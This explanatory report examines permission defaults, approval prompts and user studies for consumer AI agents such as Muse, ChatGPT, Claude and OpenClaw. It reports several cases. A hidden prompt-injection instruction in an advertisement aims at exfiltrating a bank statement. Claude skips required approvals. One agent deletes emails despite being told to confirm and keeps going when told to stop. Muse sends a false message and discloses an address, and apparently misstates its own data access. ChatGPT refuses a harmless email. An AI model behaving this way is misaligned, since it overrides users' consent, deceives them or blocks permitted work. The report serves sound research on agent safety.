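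Some individual apps offer the fourth level, but the menu that covers all her apps doesn't. An approval prompt may also include an "Always allow" button if she connected the account herself. She could therefore let ChatGPT use her calendar freely and still have it ask about her mail. This is a sensible limit, since one careless choice can't open every account at once.

In September, OpenAI extended the low-risk default to medical information. According to the *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), new connections to health data now start at the same level as the user's other apps. If she hasn't changed that level, ChatGPT can use the data whenever it seems relevant. It should still stop before emailing a running partner a training plan based on the data.

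OpenAI's reason was that more than 70% of people who had connected health data already let ChatGPT use it without asking each time. That is a fair argument about convenience, but up to 30% had not, and new users who share their caution now have to find the setting that makes ChatGPT ask first. Health data is also hard to make private again once it has entered a conversation. OpenAI could have kept the old default, which would have required only a single tap from the majority.

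### ChatGPT on the user's own computer

OpenAI's desktop app can work with files on the user's computer. According to OpenAI's *Permission modes*, it starts with permission to read and edit files in its own workspace and asks before using the internet or going beyond that workspace. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* reports that the safest of the three permission levels was the one switched on.

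The other two levels are auto-review, in which a model decides on requests for more access, and full access, which lets ChatGPT edit any file and run commands online without approval. Users must enable each level in the general settings before it appears in the app's permission menu, and then select it there. A user annoyed by a prompt therefore can't remove all the protection with one click.

The app can also read and send text messages on newer Macs, and by default it asks the user to approve the words and the recipients. For websites that offer tools directly to agents, OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* states that a website's instructions cannot authorise ChatGPT to share information or take sensitive actions. OpenAI describes the safeguard as a review by ChatGPT before each use of a tool. An automated review can make mistakes, so this is not a fixed limit.

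### Dots

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI introduced *dots*, agents that keep working between conversations. They are available to adults on two of its expensive plans, though at launch they were unavailable on Pro, the personal plan, in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Pro costs at least $100 a month, and CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* describes mostly workplace tasks, so few households are likely to have one yet.

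Each dot, OpenAI's autonomous agent for ChatGPT users, has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Users choose which apps it connects to and can set rules for when it acts alone and when it must ask, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users*. This gives users a lot of control, but they have to think of the rules themselves.

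A dot without a task looks through her connected apps for useful things to do. The Indian Express's *OpenAI's Dots explained* reports that it can only read while it does this, a default that applies without any rule from her. It can't send messages, change anything in an app or control the browser. If the dot found the shoe advertisement with the hidden instruction during this time, it couldn't email the bank statement to the stranger. It could still remember something false from the email and use it in a later task, because dots carry what they learn from one conversation to the next.

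Since late October, some American users have been able to text their dots. OpenAI writes that a dot can exchange texts only with its owner. This closes the route by which strangers reached some OpenClaw agents, though the texts pass through another company, Linq.

### Claude, Windows and OpenClaw

Anthropic's Claude apps let users choose which tools to switch on and set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". A user can let Claude read her calendar without asking but require approval for each invitation. These settings can separate private changes from ones that reach other people, as a safe default should, but the user has to set this up herself.

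Microsoft has put some of its agent controls into the operating system. Windows Latest described them in December 2025, when they were available only in test versions of Windows 11, so the finished product may differ. The agent features were off by default. Once they were switched on, an agent still had to ask before opening the user's personal files, and the user could answer "always allow", "ask every time" or "never allow".

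A user could allow or refuse access separately for each agent, but each decision covered six folders together: Desktop, Documents, Downloads, Music, Pictures and Videos. A user who wanted an agent to sort the receipts in her Downloads folder would also have to give it access to any tax returns in Documents and family photos in Pictures. Agents did not need permission to open folders that were accessible to every account on the computer.

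Microsoft's documentation had earlier implied that switching on the features automatically gave agents access to all six folders, but Microsoft clarified the consent step after Windows Latest asked about it. Each agent also got a page in the system settings where the user could change her decision about access. The main advantage of putting this control in the operating system is that she doesn't have to rely on each agent's maker to provide a way to withdraw access.

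No company runs OpenClaw for its users. Its documented defaults, as of 25 November 2026, mainly limit who can reach the agent. OpenClaw also includes a command that checks whether an installation has moved away from those defaults and can repair some of the problems. Commercial products could usefully copy this check, perhaps as a monthly reminder, but in OpenClaw it helps only people who are comfortable typing commands. Stricter configurations are available, but owners have to find and apply them.

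### The documented defaults compared

Muse, ChatGPT, Claude and Windows all offer a fixed menu of permissions, so their documented settings can be compared directly. The last column matters most to someone who later changes their mind.

| Product and date | Connected at the start | What waits for approval | What the user can allow permanently | What stays restricted | How to withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
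| Muse, November 2026 | Facebook, Instagram and Threads, if in the same Accounts Center | Sending email, buying | Many tasks, but not purchases | Every purchase; login codes and reset links | Change the permission or disconnect the service |
| ChatGPT's connected apps, August–September 2026 | Apps the user connects, and some that are available automatically | Higher-risk actions | All supported actions, in some apps | Some sensitive actions, which ChatGPT may refuse | Disconnect the account; lowering the permission level is not enough |
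| ChatGPT's cloud browser, October 2026 | No signed-in websites | Each new website; payments and bookings | Every website | Payments and bookings | Block the website and clear its saved login |
| Claude apps, 2026 | Tools the user switches on | Actions set to "needs approval" | Individual actions | Actions the user has blocked | Change the action's setting or switch off the tool |
| Agents in Windows 11 test versions, December 2025 | Folders open to every account on the computer | The six personal folders | The six folders, for each agent | Other folders private to the user | Choose "never allow" in the system settings |

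Withdrawing ChatGPT's access to a mailbox can take two steps. OpenAI tells users to disconnect the account to stop future access, and adds that the mail provider may have its own control for ending the link. Lowering the mail app's permission makes ChatGPT ask more often but leaves the mailbox connected.

### Training on what the agent sees

By default, Meta uses people's interactions with Muse for training. The user can turn this off under "Data controls". If she leaves it on, Meta removes details such as names, email addresses and phone numbers, and doesn't use interactions that contain her private messages, including emails and Instagram direct messages. Meta also keeps her conversations with Muse out of its advertising systems.

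Excluding private messages protects the people who write to a user, but the wording may leave a gap. If a user tells Muse in her own words that her brother is in debt and asks how to help, she hasn't shown it a private message, so his debt might still end up in the training data, without his name. For people who don't use Muse, Meta says it doesn't link information from outside sources to any Meta account or store it in a way that lets Meta reasonably identify them.

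OpenAI's default for training on user data is harder to establish because the old help page for agent mode is inconsistent. According to one passage, OpenAI uses Plus and Pro users' data to improve its models if they have opted in. According to another, staff may look at their content for this purpose unless they have opted out. The page also explains how to turn training off, which suggests that it is on by default. The cloud browser follows the same account settings.

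According to the page, OpenAI doesn't train on companies' data by default. Agent mode was also off in large organisations until an administrator enabled it. The same is true of dots. Organisations that employ somebody to check the settings therefore start with the more protective ones, while the page doesn't make clear what the default is for households, which will probably never check.

In OpenClaw, the answer depends on the model. Owners can connect models from different companies, and each company has its own rules on training.

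### What happened when researchers tried the settings

Michael and Roesner, of the University of Washington, tested the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's ordinary chat, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. All except Codex, a tool for programmers, are products a household might use. They created a new account for each one in a clean environment so no earlier choices could affect the result.

They gave the chatbots access to a test Gmail account and the desktop agents access to a folder. They then asked for simple tasks, such as drafting and sending an email, under every available setting. Finally, they withdrew the permission and asked again to see whether the agent would fail, as it should.

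ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission settings for its remote browser. In ordinary chat, ChatGPT needed the user's permission to access Gmail, but in agent mode it opened Gmail through the browser without a permission check. Users who had been careful about connecting their email could lose that protection by switching to agent mode.

In ordinary chat, ChatGPT asked for approval of every action that had a permission attached, and the researchers found no way to grant approval in advance. It also refused to send a harmless email they had written because the text looked like a prompt injection.

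The researchers' most surprising result was that Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, even with the setting for creating drafts on "Needs approval". The browser's log showed that the app had marked the action as needing no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request.

They conclude that Claude uses a model to review actions under this setting without telling the user. The log is good evidence that the app skipped the approval. Claude's explanation is much weaker evidence, because a model can give a plausible reason for something it had no part in deciding, and nobody outside Anthropic can inspect the software. However, they reproduced the behaviour on at least three occasions in June and July.

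A draft does little harm, since the user can delete it and nobody else sees it. Many users who had asked for a draft would also find an approval prompt pointless. But "Needs approval" was the strictest setting that still let Claude do the job, so someone who wanted Claude to ask every time could only block the action altogether. The researchers do not report Claude sending an email without asking.

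In Claude Cowork, the researchers could not take back access to a folder. A new task started without the earlier permissions, as it should. But the old task stayed in the app's history and still had its access when they reopened it, despite an on-screen warning that suggested otherwise. If the woman lets Cowork delete duplicate photos in June and returns to that conversation in October with a new request, Cowork can still delete from the folder. As far as the researchers could tell, only the operating system's own controls or uninstalling the app would end this access.

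Codex handled its automated reviewer more openly, leaving it off by default and providing a clearly labelled setting to turn it on or off. Once on, the reviewer applied to every tool in the session, so a programmer couldn't use it for reading files while keeping manual approval for running commands.

The tests were careful but small. They covered two companies and a few simple tasks, and the paper gives no figure for how often Claude skipped an approval. Both companies have since replaced the models that the products ran on. The tests showed that a setting failed to work as labeled, but they can't show that the other settings always work.

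### What has changed since the tests

| What the researchers found, May–July 2026 | What the makers have changed or announced |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its browser | OpenAI withdrew agent mode; the cloud browser asks before each new website |
| ChatGPT's chat asked about every action and offered no standing permissions | Low-risk actions now run without asking, and some apps offer "Always allow" |
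| Claude sometimes skipped approval under "Needs approval" | No known fix; Anthropic announced auto mode as the default in most Claude apps |
| Reopened Cowork tasks kept their access to folders | No known fix |
| Codex's automated reviewer was off by default | It is still off in the desktop app that now includes Codex |

OpenAI's browser now asks the user about each new website, whereas the tested version asked for nothing. Its chat product, which asked about everything in the tests, now asks about less. This second change may be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI notes that the available controls depend on the account and the app, and the researchers' new account may not have shown them. Both changes are documented, but the researchers have not repeated their tests on the new versions.

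On 2 July, Michael and Roesner told Anthropic about the skipped approvals. Their paper, which cites news articles they read as late as 7 October, mentions no reply or fix. Anthropic may have changed the software without announcing it.

Anthropic's October announcement about auto mode changes how the finding can be interpreted. Users in auto mode at least know that a model decides which actions can run, which addresses the complaint about secrecy. Auto mode doesn't help users who want to answer every question themselves, unless "Needs approval" now actually requires their approval.

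Withdrawing access is also a problem in agents other than Cowork. Michael and Roesner cite a 2026 survey of 18 web agents, in which Zhang and Wang found that options for withdrawing a permission were often missing or misleading, and that a permission a user thought she was giving for one action could cover much more of the system. These problems may matter more to a non-expert than the starting value of any one setting, because a permission granted by mistake does little harm if she can reliably withdraw it.

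### What researchers have proposed instead

The other half of Michael and Roesner's paper covers what products could offer. They started with 30 proposals from 2024 to 2026 and excluded nine, for reasons such as giving every user the same rules or not describing a working design. The remaining 21 systems let users have their own rules.

Twelve of the 21 try to save the user work. In six, the user writes rules in ordinary language, such as "never share my passport number except with an airline". In five others, the user writes no rules, and the system predicts them from the user's request or from what the agent is doing. The last one uses a few of the user's past decisions to predict the rest.

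Eleven systems express their rules in a precise form that software can check, and twelve enforce their rules in a way that always gives the same answer. Twelve also save the user work. Of those, five enforce rules predictably and two use precise rules, but none does both. The passport example shows why few systems combine these strengths. Someone or something has to decide what counts as an airline, and a model that translates the user's sentence into a rule can translate it wrongly.

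Two systems nearly have all three properties. AC4A lets users choose between ordinary language and a menu, but it relies on each outside tool to enforce the rules, and a tool's maker might use a model for that. Prudentia, the planning agent from Kolluri and colleagues, falls short only because it relies so much on the user's approval. Eleven systems have precise rules, but none comes with a proof that its software enforces them correctly.

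Most of the commercial products let users change a permission later, though the change doesn't always work. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly do, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Two other proposals treat each of the user's answers as a lasting preference that she can't correct. If she once approved a message to her sister's old address in a hurry, such a system might keep approving messages to that address.

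The proposals also leave out some household worries. Nearly all assume that the agent's maker can be trusted. Only GAAP addresses users who want to keep their private data off the maker's servers. Only GuardAgent addresses a dishonest user among several people who share an agent, such as a teenager who uses his mother's permissions.

Four of the five commercial agents relied at least partly on asking the user to approve actions as they came up, and Codex and Claude added a reviewing model. Only three of the 21 proposals ask the user this way. Michael and Roesner expect constant prompts to wear people out, so that they ignore warnings or grant too much.

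## Does asking for approval protect non-experts?

Muse, ChatGPT and Claude wait for the user's approval before taking certain actions. This protects users only if they refuse actions they don't want, and researchers have only recently begun to test whether people outside the software industry do so.

### What only the user knows

Some decisions depend on facts that no software has. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that manages a mailbox and is asked to forward the details of a family reunion. The sender may or may not be a relative, and the right answer may depend on "context that only the user has". The woman with the family agent might know that her cousin changed his email address after his divorce. A filter would detect only that the address is not in her address book, and an automated reviewer could only guess.

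A prompt also lets the user see the details before deciding, whereas a setting chosen in advance has to cover messages that nobody has written yet. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that an agent often discovers which data it needs only while it is working. The agent therefore can't request every permission at installation, as phone apps once did.

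Enforced approval is also much harder for an agent to bypass than a typed instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. If separate code had held each deletion until she approved it, the messages would have stayed in her inbox.

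### Approval by habit

The main objection is *approval fatigue*, in which people who face too many prompts stop reading them and press "allow". This worry predates AI agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies of Android phones in which people paid limited attention to permission requests and had limited understanding of them. Research on browser warnings found that people paid less attention to a warning after seeing it repeatedly, an effect called habituation.

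Phones now mostly ask users for permission when an app tries to access a resource. Wu and colleagues think this suits phones because an app needs only a few resources. An agent may need a dozen pieces of information to book one holiday.

Most of the evidence about agents comes from programmers. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 93% of permission prompts, but most of those requests may have deserved approval. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) is more informative because it follows people over time as they review code written by agents. Approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of code from Copilot and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of code from Devin, another coding agent. Among reviewers whose rate changed by at least five points, it rose for 65%. Some may have learned, correctly, that the agent could be trusted, but the effort reviewers put into their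 comments points more towards habituation.

Reading an approval prompt carefully doesn't help if the prompt leaves out what the agent's action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, mostly from technical users. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent run everything without asking. In 31, including some of those 80, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. One such command, "python3 setup.py", looks routine but runs whatever code is in setup.py.

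These results could overstate or understate the problem at home. Programmers may face hundreds of prompts in a session. People at home will probably see far fewer, but they will also understand less of a technical prompt.

### Supervising an assistant for a day

Yan ran the experiment closest to household use. In August 2026, 113 American adults who didn't work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day. The assistant sorted out their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for those tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

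Everyone saw the same plain descriptions, with the data, recipient or amount involved. The three groups differed in how they gave permission:

- In the first group, 34 people allowed or refused every action.
- In the second, an automated reviewer let 8 actions run and passed the other 10 to the user. This group had 44 people.
- In the third, 35 people first set four rules, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For each they chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never". None of the answers was preselected.

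| Result | Approval of every action | Automated reviewer | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10, so they had settled few decisions in advance. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, 199 triggered prompts, and users approved 133 of those. Another 15 ran automatically, and "never" rules stopped 31. In total, 97 of the 245 did not go through.

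The automated reviewer flagged all seven overreach actions, so overreach went through in that group only when a person approved it. These participants knew that the assistant would ask for approval only when it was unclear whether an action fitted the request, so the prompt was already a mild warning. They still approved nearly half the overreach. A maker that relies on an automated reviewer to find suspicious actions should not assume that users will reject them.

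We can't infer much from this about how reliable reviewers are, because everyone in the group received the same set of decisions, which the model had made before the experiment.

### Were the approvals mistakes?

The answer depends on the action. The table shows how often people approved each one when a prompt appeared.

| Action outside the task | Approval of every action | Automated reviewer | Users' own rules |
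|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |

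Nearly everybody approved the call to the airport, which is hard to count as a failure of protection. Excluding that call lowers the approval rates to about 32%, 40% and 61%. Some people may also have wanted the insurance once they saw the price. On the last screen, participants said whether they were fine with each action that had run. Their answers could have separated welcome surprises from mistakes, but the paper doesn't report them.

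Participants' earlier answers suggest that at least some approvals went against what they wanted. Before the simulated day, all participants said how an assistant should handle examples of overreach actions. In the group with rules, participants were asked to approve 56 overreach actions even though they had answered "never" to a matching example, and they approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds after seeing the details, or just let the actions through.

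People more likely approved overreach because the requests sounded helpful than because they were tired of prompts. A good assistant might offer to read bank transactions to plan a travel budget, and people may have judged whether the offer was reasonable without checking whether they had asked for it. Fatigue is a poor explanation because the session lasted only 11 minutes. People with their own rules took about nine seconds per prompt, which is long enough to read one sentence. The group with the reviewer also saw eight fewer prompts than the group that approved everything, but blocked no more overreach.

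It is harder to explain why people with their own rules approved so much more than the others when the prompts used the same words. Part of the reason may be that the most cautious people chose "never" and so dropped out of the comparison. But the figure for overreach blocked includes their automatic refusals and is still the lowest of the three. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that the remaining requests were safe, but Yan's data can't show whether it did. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a maker can't use that feeling as evidence that a design protects users.

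### How far to trust the result

A single author ran the study without institutional funding or a formal ethics review. The tasks were simulated, so participants could not actually lose $25 or a timesheet. People might be more careful with their own money, or less careful when an agent interrupts them at work.

The software first assigned people to the groups at random. Yan later recruited more people for the group with rules only, to bring it closer in size to the others. Before that, the 16 people with rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than those who approved everything. In the full sample, the gap was 20.1 points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The added recruits therefore probably didn't create the result, though 16 is a very small group.

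The gap between the rules and the reviewer was 14.5 points (3.2 to 25.8). After a correction for testing several hypotheses, this gap was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.068), but the gap between the rules and approving each action still was (p = 0.009). The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that these rules protected people less than approving each action did, but only weak evidence that they protected them less than the reviewer did.

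All the overreach in the experiment came from the assistant itself, with no attacker involved. People who let an assistant buy a lounge pass might well refuse to let it send their bank statement to a stranger, but the experiment can't show whether they would.

### What people share when an agent asks

Approving an action often means sharing data to complete it. Wu and colleagues studied this with 205 American participants, who trained an imaginary personal assistant through a website. Each person answered 20 permission questions by choosing to always share, share this time, refuse this time or never share. Five questions included data that the task didn't need. The researchers first asked participants about privacy, which tends to make people more careful, and included a warning in every permission question that the agent might request the wrong data.

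Even so, 95.1% of participants chose "always share" at least once. Only 3.0% never shared anything unnecessary, and 90% overshared in at least 15.4% of their requests. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* says about 90% overshared in at least some scenarios, but the paper's figure is 97%.

The harm from this varies a lot. People overshared the name of a workplace chat group 88.9% of the time, which would rarely matter. They were much more careful with sensitive data, and sometimes withheld information the task needed. They withheld a Social Security number in 46.3% of cases and a child's name in 65.1%. A household agent might then fail to complete a school form, although the researchers note that a made-up name would be enough for some tasks.

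Choices also varied with the kind of task. People chose "always share" for 55.6% of data requests about entertainment but only 22.2% of those about finance. Even within travel, they chose it for 43.9% of requests for calendar data and 17.8% of requests for cloud storage documents such as passport scans. A single answer for all travel requests would be wrong for many people.

The participants also told the researchers which data they thought each task needed. When they believed that unneeded data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. When they recognised that it was unnecessary, they still shared it 37.6% of the time. So a clearer explanation of why the agent requests data would help only up to a point.

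Visible mistakes did make people more cautious. For requests that contained only necessary data, 82.8% of people chose "always share" at least once, compared with 74.4% for requests that included unnecessary data. As in Yan's experiment, participants faced no real consequences for their choices.

### Could software learn the answers?

If people dislike frequent prompts and often answer them badly, a maker could try to predict each user's answers. Wu and colleagues built a predictor that gives a language model the user's earlier answers, along with suggestions based on people with similar habits. It predicted 85.1% of the tested decisions correctly.

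The predictor's accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. People had chosen to share in 69% of those decisions, so a program that always predicted sharing would have been right just as often. Without any earlier answers from the user, the predictor was right only 66.9% of the time. Its accuracy rose by 10.8 points after it learned from one to four of the user's earlier queries, but a new user of a household agent would have no earlier queries for it to learn from.

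The test also left out every case in which a person wanted to be asked again next time. Those were more than half of the answers, and presumably the harder ones. Using only the predictor's high-confidence predictions raised accuracy to 94.4% but covered just 25.9% of requests. For payment details, its accuracy was 59.1%, mostly because it refused requests that people would have allowed. It would have shared the data in 15.2% of the cases where people had refused.

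In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025), people instead describe their privacy preferences in their own words, and a language model applies them to requests from phone apps. The models' decisions reflected general human judgement. Help Net Security's *AI vs. you* describes what seems to be the same study, with more than 300 participants and over 14,000 decisions. However, phone apps request permissions from a fixed list, so predicting answers for them is easier than for an agent that could request almost anything.

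A predictor also learns what a person tends to choose, and those choices may not protect her. If the woman approves messages without reading them, the predictor will learn to approve messages. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 programmers and software professionals and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and shouldn't count as a stable preference.

Brigham and colleagues compared six designs for involving users in permission decisions across three scenarios. They found that user input could greatly strengthen privacy and security, that AI assistance could reduce the mental effort, and that no single design was always best. However, all the answers came from three simulated users. Simulation is an easy way to find designs that fail when a user gets tired, but it can't measure how much effort a real person would need or show that real people would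 give the careful answers the benefit depends on.

### What makes a prompt useful?

The woman can't judge a request if the prompt doesn't show what will happen. Wang and colleagues found products whose prompts read "Allow this action?" with no context. The most common prompts in their survey showed a raw command on one line, and a few systems explained why an action was risky. For the hidden instruction in the shoe advertisement, a useful prompt would show the name of the bank statement, the stranger's full address and a note that she has never written to that address. It could also include a reminder that she asked only for a summary of her mail.

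Naming the data, recipient or amount in an approval prompt seems likely to help, but nobody has shown by how much. Everyone in Yan's experiment saw these details in plain words, so there were no vaguer prompts to compare against. Participants still approved at least 40% of the overreach, so the details aren't enough on their own.

The plain words also have to be correct. Yan separately built a program that uses a language model to decide from a tool's description whether the tool spends, sends, deletes and so on. In a simulation of "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked and stopped 4% that it should have let through. A "never delete" rule with that many gaps would be risky as the only protection for a family's photos. The test included many deliberately difficult tools, so a maker with only a few tools of its own could probably do better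 by labelling each one by hand.

When a prompt appears also matters. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou et al., 2025), 48 people checked an agent's work either midway through a task or only at the end. Checking midway cut the time to finish by 13.54%, and 81% of participants strongly preferred it. That is a good reason to show the woman the chosen train before the agent books the hotel around it, although these figures measure speed and preference rather than safety.

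Salerno and colleagues would also separate refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. If the woman declines a train ticket, her refusal doesn't show whether she dislikes that train or doesn't want the agent to buy tickets at all. The agent may then keep proposing later trains until she gives in. A second button, such as "stop trying to buy this", would prevent that.

| Feature of the prompt | Evidence so far | What nobody has established |
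|---|---|---|
| Fewer prompts | Ten prompts blocked no more overreach than 18 in Yan's short session; reviewers of code became less careful over time | Whether fewer prompts keep non-experts attentive for months |
| Plain consequences, with recipient, amount and data | Yan showed these to every participant | How much they help compared with a vague or technical prompt |
| Checks during the task | Faster and more popular in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues | Whether people catch more overreach |
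| A note on whether the user can undo the action | Recommended by Salerno and colleagues after their study of programmers | Any effect on household users |
| The user's request beside the proposed action | Salerno and colleagues recommend separating what an agent may do from what the user intended | Whether people then notice overreach |
| A short countdown before a reversible action, with a cancel button | Suggested by Yan | Whether people cancel in time |

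The comparison with the original request looks the most promising, because the participants seem to have gone wrong by approving extras that sounded reasonable. A countdown is riskier, since doing nothing would count as approval. It might suit moving an email to the bin, but not sending one.

### When "ask" is the right default

Asking for approval is much better than letting every action run. In Yan's simulation, an agent with no checks would have carried out all seven overreach actions. When the agent asked for approval before every action, an average of 2.8 of the seven went through, as did 94.1% of the useful actions. Answering the requests took less than two and a half minutes of a user's time.

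But "ask" is a poor substitute for "off" when ordinary tasks don't need the action. Both requests to read private information in the simulated day were overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without blocking anything the user needed. Only 10 of 35 participants chose that rule. They couldn't know which requests the agent would make, and "ask" must have looked like the cautious choice. A maker can see which permissions common tasks use, so it is better placed to switch the others off in advance. It would still make some mistakes, as did the participants, whose "never" rules also blocked 11 useful actions.

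The experiment didn't test what happens when the maker has already chosen "never" for people.

"Ask" is a protective default when prompts are rare and the user can check the proposed action against something she already knows. For example, she knows whether she wanted two pairs of shoes, whether the total looks right and whether her plumber is called Martin. If the prompt shows these facts and the agent waits for her answer before acting, she has a fair chance of catching a mistake.

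Non-expert users are much less likely to make the right choice when they have to judge whether a website is genuine, whether a command is safe or whether the agent really needs last year's tax return. The agent's maker knows more about these questions, so asking users mostly shifts the decision, and perhaps the blame, to the people least able to make it. The maker should instead narrow the permission or block the action. It should do the same for a request that comes up twenty times a day, even one that is easy to understand, because by the second week users may well be approving every one.

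## What happens when people loosen the defaults?

A user who tires of a prompt can often get rid of it by pressing "always allow". That is an *override*, a change that makes a default less restrictive. It creates a *standing permission*, which covers future actions as well as the current one. The user decides with one action in mind, but the agent may rely on that answer for others she never pictured. Within days of Muse's American launch in September 2026, two men who cover technology for a living, and who probably know more about such settings than most Muse users, complained that it had gone beyond what they had allowed.

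### Robb's keyboard

Matt Robb, the Toronto reviewer whose agent gave a buyer his address, had listed a Logitech keyboard for CA$15. On a Saturday in late September, a man named Usman asked whether it was still available, and Muse immediately said it was. They agreed on a price, and Muse sent the address. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, which follows Robb's screenshots, reports that Usman reached the building at about 9:15 pm. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), citing the Guardian, adds that he had brought his wife and daughter. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply saying "Yep I'm here!", and at 9:38 he left and gave Robb a bad rating. Usman had thought he was writing to Robb, but Robb knew nothing about the exchange until Muse told him late that night.

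Robb first said he had never approved any of this. Muse wrote "I never asked for consent," which appeared to support his account. Meta executive David Singleton replied that in similar complaints, the company had consistently found that Muse followed instructions and asked for permission correctly. Sood (2026) sensibly left both explanations open in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*.

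Robb then went through the records with Meta and corrected his account. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, Muse had asked him for one-time or permanent permission to message interested buyers, and he chose "Allow Always". The messages followed a template that included the pickup address he had typed in. In Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*, he said Muse sent them to "everyone that gave me an offer". He had expected another check before Muse accepted anyone's offer.

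Meta said its review found no breach of his privacy settings. That explains the address fairly well but not the rest of the evening, and Robb's click was only one of several causes. Permission to send messages doesn't obviously include permission to accept a price, and none of these accounts quotes the full wording Robb agreed to. The message "Yep I'm here!" was false whatever he had permitted. The Los Angeles Times reports that, on another item, Muse seemingly suggested Robb would take $100 less than his minimum, which Meta acknowledged was the agent's error.

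The setting controlled whether Muse could send messages on Marketplace without asking, but Robb was thinking about decisions, such as whether to sell and whom to tell where he lives. His one answer covered all of them because Muse carried out each decision by sending a message. The woman with the family agent could make the same mistake if she always allowed replies to the school, since a reply might confirm that somebody will be at the gate at three, disclose a child's illness or promise to pay for a trip.

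Afterwards Robb told Muse, "Don't agree for pickup unless you check with me." TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* quotes Muse's apology. Muse also promised not to confirm a pickup without Robb's clear approval. If that promise was only text in the chat, the standing permission was still in force. Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps.

### Aten's messages

Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc. magazine, says he never gave the permission. He had installed Muse on an iPhone and on a Mac mini he keeps for testing agents. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* reports that Muse suggested an article about sticking with last year's iPhone, a subject Aten had been discussing with a podcast co-host in Apple's Messages app. When he asked Muse to explain, it replied that its Mac app could read incoming notifications but that it had no access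 to his chat history. Aten looked further and found that Muse was copying the Messages database itself, up to row 187,462.

Meta replied that Muse cannot do this unless the user takes several deliberate steps. According to NDTV Profit, the user must turn on both the Messages connector in Muse and Full Disk Access, a Mac setting that lets an app read other apps' files. Aten says Full Disk Access was off. Singleton answered that even a bug in Muse could not get past these protections, and that Muse's explanation about notifications was wrong.

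In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026), an independent developer, tested part of Meta's reply. He added code to his own Mac app, which like Muse runs outside Apple's sandbox, and tried to read the Messages database, but the Mac blocked the attempt. When he tried through Terminal, a program that may have wider access, the Mac showed a prompt that he thinks Aten would have noticed.

This is good evidence against a hidden route to the database, but it can't show what Aten clicked. The simplest explanation that fits both the copied database and Reece's test is that Full Disk Access was on at some point, through a step Aten didn't recognise or remember. Nobody has produced a record of such a step, and Reece's test may have missed a flaw. Reece thinks it is now very hard to work out what went wrong.

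In November, Reuters found other ways for Muse to reach private messages. With the messaging app Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group, Reuters asked Muse to read Signal chats that nobody had connected to it. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* reports that Muse read them from notifications on Android, and on a Mac by using screenshots and the accessibility permission, which lets one program operate others. Users grant these permissions when they set up Muse. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

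The testers had asked Muse for the messages, so their results don't show that it reads chats uninvited. But one Meta employee complained that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, although she hadn't knowingly connected the app. Meta says its employees use different versions from the public, according to UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats*. That is a fair caveat about the employee's complaint, but it doesn't address the test results.

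Aten's case remains unsettled, because reading the screen would not explain a copied database. But the tests make Meta's assurance less comforting. A user who refused the Messages connector and left Full Disk Access off could reasonably conclude that Muse couldn't read her chats, but another permission from the setup screens might let it. Shivam writes more generally in *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy* that a permission granted for one purpose can expose another app in ways users might not anticipate.

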